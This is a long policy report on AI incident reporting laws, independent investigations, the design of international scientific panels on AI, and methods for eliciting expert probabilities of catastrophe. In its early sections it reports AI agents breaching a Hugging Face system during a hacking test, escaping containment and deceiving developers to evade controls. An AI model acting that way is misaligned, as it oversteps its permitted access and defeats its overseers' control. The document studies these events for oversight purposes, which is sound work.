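Two state laws make some disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

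A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. A 72-hour limit would have run out on 23 July, and a 15-day limit on 4 August. Most of the delay came before OpenAI realised what had happened, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that period.

The definition of an incident matters more. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on the second provision. Lawyers could dispute whether it applied, because OpenAI was running a published test of hacking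 skill, not of whether agents will escape. The warning signs from late May would have been even less likely to count as an incident. Legislators who want companies to report such signs need to include near misses in the law's definition.

California can keep these reports from the public. Its emergency services office can pass them to the legislature and, from 2027, must publish an annual summary without company names. Committees elsewhere may therefore learn little from the reports.

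SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger to the public. The list does not include outside evaluators, so if OpenAI did fire Korbak for the way he talked to METR, this protection might not help him. New York's act leaves whistleblowers to the state's general employment law, which protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety to a supervisor or a public body.

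Members of Congress have proposed national rules. Office of Rep. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* mentions an earlier bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would create a federal system for reporting AI incidents. Another bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models and have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Audits might find problems that a company hasn't looked for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. Anthropic might not have done that review without OpenAI's disclosure.

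### Whether control of information gives companies influence

A company can influence policy through the evidence it releases, even if all of it is true. METR had published its own list of topics for an investigation of this kind, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI asked the investigators to add a question about whether the design of the test had contributed. They found that it had, because so many of the tasks were impossible. That finding is useful, but it is also more comfortable for OpenAI than one about its training would have been.

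An evaluator also needs the company to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders affected "judgment calls" as they drafted and edited the report. They stand by their conclusions, and few organisations would have been so frank, but committees that use METR's work are still relying on people who had a reason to be tactful.

Developers can reply that they understand their systems better than anyone else does. Until their third visit, the investigators misunderstood a name that kept appearing in the agents' messages, and they relied on OpenAI's staff to explain how the data had been put together. Companies also have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full description of an attack could help someone repeat it. OpenAI also published its own findings about training, which it could have kept private.

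This argument strongly supports hearing from developers, but gives little support for letting them choose the questions or edit the answers. US plane crash investigations keep these roles separate. The manufacturer's engineers help the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) understand the wreckage, but the board decides what to investigate, can subpoena records and writes the conclusions itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted AI companies to allow access like the NTSB's, or legislators to require it after serious incidents. An AI version would need staff who can analyse millions of words of agents' records, and such people are hard to hire on a government salary. Even so, it seems the best model for the most serious cases.

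Until a law creates such a body, committees can ask about the terms of access. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman in September about restrictions on independent investigators, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, a TechSpot article by midian182. A committee should also question the evaluator. It can ask who chose the dates and questions, which requests the company refused, and what the evaluator would have written if it didn't need the company to grant it access again.

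## Setting up expert reports and scientific panels

An investigation like METR's covers one incident. A government that wants to know whether AI systems in general are becoming harder to control needs people to review a whole field of research, and it usually sets up a group to do this. Three such groups were at work in 2026:

- The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on the risks of the most capable AI systems. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its second edition came out in February.
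- The EU's Scientific Panel helps the European Commission enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research for every member state. Its 40 members published a preliminary report on 1 July.

A single state can do something similar on a smaller scale, as California's governor did when he asked three academic leaders for a report on AI policy. At any scale, someone has to decide the group's purpose and members, what ties members may have, who controls the text, how to handle disagreements, and who pays.

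### The mandate

A mandate is the group's written instructions. It fixes the questions, the audience and what the group may do with its answers.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report included bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright among its subjects, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to what they call emerging risks, which arise from the most capable systems. These include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. They argue that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work. This seems a good division of labour, as long as the UN panel does cover the subjects they dropped.

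The UN's panel has the broadest mandate. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must produce a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military, and it can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its preliminary report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety (United Nations, 2026). Leaving out military uses probably made it easier for governments to agree on a panel, but the omission doesn't show that the experts are unworried about autonomous weapons.

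The EU's panel has more practical work, advising the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants lists tasks such as helping to develop tests and advising on which models pose a "systemic risk", a category that brings stricter rules. The panel can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model.

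Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN's panel recommends policies. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In June he told the General Assembly that recommendations would get the panel "very quickly politicized", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). At the meeting, China hoped for recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable", while India and Switzerland wanted the panel to stay out of policy. At the report's launch, which the United Nations also transcribed, a reporter asked why the panel hadn't recommended whether an international body should analyse models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's role.

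The rule makes sense for a panel that serves nearly 200 governments with different aims. A national panel that advises one minister needs it less and could set out several options and their likely effects, as Pielke's honest broker would.

The EU also has a separate Advisory Forum to represent people affected by the Act. Its members come from companies, campaign groups and universities, and EU agencies such as those for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In November the forum elected one co-chair for its commercial members and one for the others, as the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports. A developer can therefore make its case through the forum, but can't have an employee on the panel that might trigger an investigation of its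 products.

### A qualified alert, step by step

A qualified alert is the EU panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. Article 90 of the AI Act creates the power, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Some members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. They can start preparing an alert without the Commission's permission.
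2. They gather evidence. If at least three members want a hearing with outside experts or companies, the chair can ask the panel's secretariat to organise one. A third of the panel, which is 20 members, can authorise the lead expert on a task to ask for documents from a developer. The AI Office may refuse to request them.
3. They write the alert, which must include the facts, their reasons and a contact at the developer.
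4. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all the members, so at least 31 of the 60 have to support it.
5. The panel sends the alert through a secure online system. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do, but if it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when it has the answer.
6. The AI Office either closes the alert or acts on it. Before acting, it has to inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then demand documents, test the model, or require the developer to reduce the risk or even withdraw the model.
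7. If the AI Office acts, a lead expert and two other members of the panel advise it.

A high threshold is reasonable, because an alert could seriously damage a company even if the AI Office later closed it. But the rules on confidential documents make the threshold harder to reach. Only the lead expert and two colleagues may read what the developer hands over. If an alert depended on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 supporters would be voting on evidence they hadn't seen. The three readers could write a summary that left out trade secrets, and the panel should set out how to do this in its rules of procedure.

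Another weakness of the regulation is that the AI Office doesn't have to give the panel its reasons for closing an alert, although it must do so when it refuses a request for documents. Experts who raise an alert and hear nothing back may not bother to raise another.

The AI Office also has few people to deal with alerts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power on 2 August to demand access to advanced models. Two weeks should be enough for them to read an alert and decide whether to ask for documents, but it isn't enough to test a model.

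So far the panel has been useful without issuing a qualified alert. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents where people lost control of AI models. According to the European Commission, members also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. They then contributed questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no qualified alert, explains that the companies had to say when their models had breached containment, whether this affected the EU and what they had changed in response.

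The AI Office has more power to get answers from developers than Congressman Greg Casar, whose questions OpenAI answered mostly by pointing to public material. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a formal request or giving misleading answers. Combining the panel's knowledge of what to ask with the AI Office's power to insist on an answer may matter more than alerts, which are a last resort.

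### Nominating and appointing members

Governments have a limited role in the International AI Safety Report. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated advisers to comment on drafts. A separate team of more than 30 people wrote the report. Governments can therefore point out mistakes and feel heard, but they don't choose most of the authors.

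The United States had a representative among the advisers for the 2025 edition, but it did not back the 2026 edition and is not listed among the countries that nominated a representative. The report lost little American expertise as a result. Its writers included researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts. The damage is mainly political, because an American official who dislikes a finding can now say that the government had no part in the report. This matters because most of the leading developers are American.

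The European Commission chose the members of the EU's panel through an open call. Its regulation requires one to three experts from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Citizens of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. Eleven of the 60 members come from elsewhere, including two Americans and a Chinese researcher.

Experts on advanced AI are unevenly spread across countries, so a nationality rule can exclude a better candidate. The regulation partly allows for this, because the Commission need not fill a country's seat if no applicant from there qualifies or if doing so would leave an important field uncovered. On the other hand, regulators in a small country may find it easier to use the panel if they know someone on it.

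The UN also held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people applied for 40 places. Secretary-General António Guterres chose a balanced list with no more than two people of any nationality, and the General Assembly had to approve it.

The UN General Assembly often appoints people without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of panel members. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, reports that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

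Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not vote against just him. A single vote prevents governments from removing outspoken scientists one by one, but it also means that somebody else needs to check each candidate's ties beforehand and show that they have done so.

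In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes a dispute about how much say governments should have in the panel. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and some influence over how the panel worked. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account. Both positions are understandable. Countries with few AI researchers worry that an "independent" panel will mostly reflect the concerns of countries with many.

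### Rules on interests

The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for panels that national science academies set up, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. A panel can exclude people with certain ties, require members to disclose their ties, or ask a member to step aside from a particular decision (recusal). Most panels need a mixture of these.

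The EU's panel has the strictest conflict-of-interest rules of the three bodies. Its members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that could appear to bias them, including relevant interests of close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission publishes the declarations with members' CVs.

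Under these rules, Hanna Brandt, the invented adviser, could join the EU's panel, but her ties to the licensing campaign and to the foundation that funds her laboratory would be public. At the UN she would also have to disclose these ties, but the public would not see the disclosure. The International AI Safety Report prints each contributor's affiliation next to their name, so readers of that list would see her university but not the foundation.

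The EU's ban covers the expert's own job and contracts, but it doesn't clearly apply if the expert's employer has a contract with a developer. It also doesn't mention shares, though members would have to declare them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR both sit on the panel, and their organisations need developers' cooperation to do much of their work. If the panel considered an alert about the Hugging Face incident, Wijk would probably know more about it than any other member. A good recusal rule would let a member in this position present the evidence and answer questions, but require them to leave before the vote.

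Each recusal makes it harder for this panel to pass an alert, because an alert needs a majority of all members, including those who are recused. The panel could avoid this only if the Commission changed the regulation to require a majority of the members eligible to vote.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted tougher rules from the start. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent heavily on think tanks and universities, so the Commission can't simply "actively manage" conflicts as they arise. It also warns that a developer could overturn a decision in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cites a pharmaceuticals case where this happened. The legal point is strong for a panel with formal powers, but a ban on everyone whose university takes industry money would exclude a large share of the people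 who understand these models.

The UN's panel is more open to company staff. Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose main job is at a big American technology company. They may know things about AI that the other members don't, and they are too few to outvote the rest. But they may also be assessing evidence about their own employers' products.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published the most detailed criticism a week after the report came out. They work at Umeå University in Sweden. They point out that the report names its funders but contains no declarations of members' interests. They say that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, only that outsiders can't check. They compare it with other bodies:

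| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search them in a public database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |

Tucker and colleagues prefer the first approach, together with a standing committee on conflicts and rules on recusal.

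The panel does not seem to have replied to them publicly. Ressa had answered a similar question from the EU on 19 June, before the criticism appeared. She said that members kept their disclosures up to date, that the panel strictly limited who could enter its meetings or see its documents, and that members were very transparent about concerns "among the panel". These precautions are useful, but they require the public to trust the members to police each other. By early December 2026 the panel did not appear to have published members' declarations or a recusal policy.

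Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such ties vary in strength. A scientist whose laboratory would close without a donor's money has a strong reason to avoid upsetting that donor, while one who once accepted a train ticket does not. Published declarations would let readers tell the difference and protect members whose ties are trivial.

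### Who controls the text

The International AI Safety Report gave its writers full discretion over its content. The government nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the companies and campaign groups that reviewed drafts could not insist on changes. The UN's panel has similar freedom, since its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The EU publishes its panel's opinions, but it can hold back those that would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, an exception vague enough to cover an embarrassing opinion.

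Governments have much more control over reports on climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks scientists to write long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers. Governments help decide the questions and comment on drafts. Their delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. A sentence normally stays only if no government objects, and the authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

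This procedure makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary, because its own delegate accepted every line. It also gives each government a chance to weaken the text. In 2014, for example, governments removed from a summary the figures that showed how emissions had grown in richer and poorer groups of countries. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

The procedure is also slow. According to Oweke, the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a set of reports, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. AI changes too quickly for that schedule. Bengio and colleagues found that in a single year, the length of programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. A report on AI that took six years would be too outdated to be useful when it was published. Ressa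 said the UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, but even that report had data only up to May when it came out on 1 July.

A panel can let governments comment on its report without giving them control over it. An Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed that an advisory council review the UN panel's report. Governments could also have a fixed period, such as three weeks, to comment on a draft. The panel would publish each comment with its response and keep the final decision. Governments would then have less reason to complain that they had been ignored, and readers could see which governments had asked for changes.

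Authors who control a report's text won't necessarily choose their material well. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN's report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, such as scores on standard tests and estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling.

The panel could hardly avoid evidence from sources close to developers, since developers hold so much of it. But it could label each important figure to show whether it came from a developer, an evaluator that needed the developer's permission, or someone who tested a public model independently. Sources "close to developers" differ considerably in reliability. The best-known estimates of doubling time, for example, come from METR, which is not a developer.

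They also object that the report gives prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, which some of the panel's best-known members study, and much less space to harms and inequalities that existing systems already cause. They add that it dwells on the weaknesses of AI laws and treaties that have barely been tested, instead of building on those already in force.

The evidence for this objection is mixed. Three of the report's seven fields are the economy, human rights and democracy, and personal wellbeing, including child safety. Bengio said the whole panel chose the seven, and Ressa said that members from developing countries pressed for more on AI's benefits. A risk that could kill millions may also deserve a lot of space even if unlikely. But the panel hasn't published how it ranked subjects, so readers can't tell whether catastrophic risks are prominent because of the evidence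 or because of who took part. A page explaining which topics the panel considered and why it gave some more space would make this much easier to judge.

Tucker and colleagues disclose that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel and that their laboratory receives EU grants. These interests may make them slightly more favourable to the EU's AI Act, one of the laws they want the report to build on. They don't affect the point about missing declarations, which anyone can check.

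### Recording disagreement

When 40 people have to agree on a text, they tend to remove whatever any of them disputes. Ressa told the General Assembly that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and also that the panel had built "toward the center". These descriptions are not quite consistent, because if the text is near the centre of the members' views, some of them are probably less worried than it suggests, and others more.

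At a meeting in Madrid in April, the panel's members agreed that each would read the finished report and decide whether to sign off on it. Anyone who refused could have their disagreement noted at the end of the report, so that no single member could block publication. Bengio said nobody had used this option.

Tucker and colleagues complain that the result is a smooth consensus, with only a remark that "no member endorses every point". According to Bengio's account, members had a way to object, which partly answers this complaint. But they could only say yes or no to the whole report. An economist who accepted everything except one sentence on job losses would have to choose between publicly protesting against four months of her colleagues' work and saying nothing, and most people would say nothing. It would be better to let her attach a two-line note to that sentence.

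The International AI Safety Report has a more flexible rule. Under its principles, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises, authors should acknowledge where experts disagree and why. Disagreement among experts outside the team therefore counts too, which matters because a like-minded team might have no disagreements of its own. If the contributors can't settle a difference among themselves, the report can note the dissenting view.

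The EU's regulation relies on majority votes and doesn't mention minority opinions. For a qualified alert, this could deprive the AI Office of useful information, since an alert passed with 31 votes doesn't deserve the same confidence as one passed with 58. The panel should send the vote count and the minority's main reasons with each alert.

### Who pays, and who runs the office

The EU pays panel members for tasks the AI Office requests, if they serve as the lead expert or one of the two helpers. It does not pay for work that members start themselves, including alerts, although it covers travel. This is an odd incentive, since independence matters most for unprompted warnings. A small fund that the chair could spend without the Commission's approval would solve the problem and probably cost very little.

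Members of the UN's panel are unpaid, according to a UN official at a briefing summarised by Citizen Portal. Ressa said members had spent far more time on the report than they expected, and Bengio mentioned two or three meetings a week. A professor with a secure salary or an employee of a large company can manage this much unpaid work, but a freelance researcher in Kampala may not be able to, even if the call for applicants was open.

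The panel also needs money for its other costs. In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues note that the report doesn't give the amounts or any conditions attached. They suggest that donors pay into a common pool, so nobody can connect a government's gift with a particular piece of work. In his briefing, Bengio asked member states to fund more in-person meetings. He had little choice, but it is awkward for scientists to ask for money from governments their evidence may embarrass.

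Each body also needs a secretariat, the staff who arrange meetings, circulate drafts and keep records. They can influence a report without writing any of it, for example by deciding which comments reach the authors first. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the International AI Safety Report. The rest came from Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. This arrangement provides staff who understand the subject, but gives the UK government more contact with the authors than the other 28 governments have.

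At the UN, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. Oweke says governments had not wanted to leave this job to that office, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation because the office has its own policy aims. In the press release for the preliminary report, the office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities the report described "impossible to set aside", an unusual comment from the head of a support office that is supposed to be neutral and stay out of the scientific work.

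### Balance and open meetings under US law

The United States has had general rules on expert panels since 1972, when Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The act applies to most groups of outsiders that advise the president or a federal agency. It doesn't apply to witnesses at congressional hearings or to the three international bodies.

The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The agency must announce meetings in advance and normally hold them in public. People can read the minutes and working papers. A federal official must attend each meeting. The agency can close a meeting for a specific legal reason, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets.

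None of the three bodies has a comparable rule about points of view. The EU and the UN balance nationality, gender and field of expertise, but a panel could meet these requirements and still consist entirely of people who expect an AI catastrophe, or of people who think the idea is absurd. The organisers of the International AI Safety Report chose to include a range of opinion anyway, though their successors could choose differently. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology that people can manage with familiar methods.

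A requirement that panels balance opinions is hard to enforce. Some American courts have declined to rule on whether a committee was balanced because the law gives no clear test. A panel doesn't need someone to defend a view that the evidence has refuted. A more practical rule would require organisers to list the main disputes in the field before they appoint anyone, then explain which members take each side.

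Open meetings also have drawbacks. Ressa presented limits on access as a way to prevent interference, and companies would certainly send people to watch if the panel let them in. Members may also find it harder to change their minds in front of an audience. For a panel on AI, it seems best to gather evidence in public and draft in private, then publish the comments on the draft. The EU's panel already has to publish who took part in its hearings and what they concluded.

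### The three bodies compared

A government starting its own panel could borrow from each of these. The EU's published declarations and its means of obtaining companies' documents are most worth copying. An open call like the UN's would help the panel find lesser-known experts, provided it paid them. The International AI Safety Report has the best review process, because governments can comment on drafts without controlling them.

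| | International AI Safety Report | EU Scientific Panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review evidence on emerging risks; no policy recommendations | Advise on enforcing the AI Act; warn about dangerous models | Review AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military; no policy recommendations |
| Who nominates | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, not writers | Experts apply through an open call | Experts apply through an open call; states can also nominate |
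| Who appoints | The UK commissioned the chair | European Commission | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Size | More than 100 experts, including over 30 writers | 60 | 40 |
| Interests | Affiliations printed in the report | No job or contract with a provider; public declarations | Members disclose interests, but not publicly; company staff can join |
| Control of the text | Writers | Panel, though the EU can withhold sensitive opinions | Panel |
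| Dissent | Report can note dissenting views | Majority vote; no rule on minority opinions | Members can have their disagreement noted at the end |
| Money and staff | Secretariat from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila | Commission pays for tasks it requests and supplies the secretariat | Members unpaid; three governments and a foundation fund the work; UN secretariat |
| Access to companies' documents | Voluntary | Through the AI Office, which can refuse | Voluntary |

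## Asking experts for probabilities and reporting disagreement

Two panel members who disagree about the danger of AI may differ by a factor of two or a factor of a hundred, and a legislator needs to know which. Experts can show this by giving probabilities, but only if they are all answering the same question, which they often aren't in hearings.

### Why "how likely is catastrophe?" fails

The question leaves out the event, the date and the conditions. One witness may be thinking of human extinction by 2100 and another of a cyberattack that blacks out a state next year. One may assume that Congress does nothing and another that it passes strict laws. If one answers 2% and the other 40%, they may not disagree. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast to the Senate at least included a date.

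*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This version of the question had no date. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median of about 50% to a very similar question. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried than most, but some of the gap may come from different ideas of "disempowerment".

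Many witnesses avoid numbers altogether. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, says "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He thinks prominent experts have little reason to be more precise, because they could lose status if a number proved wrong.

A committee can fix the question before the hearing. Suppose it is considering a bill that requires outside testing of AI models before release.

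| Missing part | The committee's choice |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system, acting without a person's instruction, causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Date | By 31 December 2031 |
| Conditions | First if Congress passes no new AI law, then if it passes this bill by July 2027 |
| Who decides whether it happened | The Government Accountability Office |

An expert might answer 6% without the bill and 5% with it. The difference is the most useful part, because it shows the expert expects the bill to remove about a sixth of the risk.

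The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked its panel of AI experts a question of this kind in May and June 2026. The event was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers:

| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
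|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is only a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel gave both the highest and the lowest figures, and the highest is 125 times the lowest. The panel's median probability for a much smaller event, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, was 62%. A witness could therefore truthfully tell a committee that experts put the risk at 0.08% or at 62%, depending on which question the witness cited.

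Precise wording can also exclude relevant events. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

### From a question to a published range

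Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgements. It usually has six steps:

1. **Define the event.** The organisers test the wording on a few people first. The organisers of *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) got full sets of estimates from only seven experts, and had to discard data from two who had misread the question.
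2. **Collect private estimates.** Each expert writes down a number and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's, so nobody simply follows the most famous person in the group.
3. **Share the reasons.** The organisers circulate them without names.
4. **Let people revise.** They do this privately and may keep their first answer.
5. **Combine the estimates.** The organisers choose the method in advance. Otherwise they could pick whichever average supports their own view.
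6. **Publish the spread.** Readers see every estimate, along with the main reasons for the high and low ones.

The order of questions also matters. In the same study, experts assessed tasks from easiest to hardest, and some felt inclined to raise their probability with each task. Shuffling the tasks would help with this.

A committee could do the first four steps by email in the two weeks before a hearing, then use the hearing to ask why the answers differ.

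### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give anonymous estimates, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then estimate again, often for three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to contradict famous ones, and for famous researchers to change their position. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual judgements in 12 studies and less accurate in two. Many of those studies used students, so they are only moderate evidence about AI specialists.

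The method is slow and can be expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Some experts also drop out, and those who stay may move towards the middle because they are tired of defending an unusual answer. Agreement in the last round therefore doesn't prove that the group has learned anything.

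For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. They did identify findings that would change some minds, such as an evaluator showing by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing which findings would matter is probably more useful to a legislator than a compromise figure would have been.

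*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk. For 18 types, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Even with practical safety measures, they put the chance above 5% for every type.

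These figures are hard to add up. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts imply only about 15% by 2031 for an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower death toll. The two estimates could be compatible, since one disaster might count under several types of risk and some losses build up gradually. But people who rate a long list one item at a time may also give each item a non-negligible probability, so organisers should also ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

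AI models could make all this cheaper, and *Scalable Delphi* tests them as panellists. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A committee that wants to know what a bill would change needs answers to conditional questions. Kauk asked 241 models the undated extinction question, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Some models cited experts or surveys in their explanations, so they were probably repeating what people had written. A committee should not treat the models' agreement as a sign that experts agree.

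### Cooke's performance weighting

Delphi studies usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These are questions from the experts' own field, asked alongside the real ones, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts answer with ranges instead of single numbers. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert with only nine correct ranges is badly overconfident and may get no weight. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range is almost certain to contain the true value. An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the narrowness score, or zero if accuracy falls below a minimum.

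*Expert Elicitation* reviews 33 uses of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test them. Weighting experts by their performance also worked better than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, when analysts compared the two approaches on questions they had not used to set the weights.

Performance weighting takes more work than a simple average, and it can give one or two people most of the weight. Committees also shouldn't use it to pick a single expert to rely on. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) found that both performance weighting and equal weighting did significantly better than relying on the best expert.

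The bigger difficulty with AI is finding calibration questions that resemble a catastrophe. Organisers can test experts on next year's benchmark scores, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would not have favoured either side of the disagreement about those risks.

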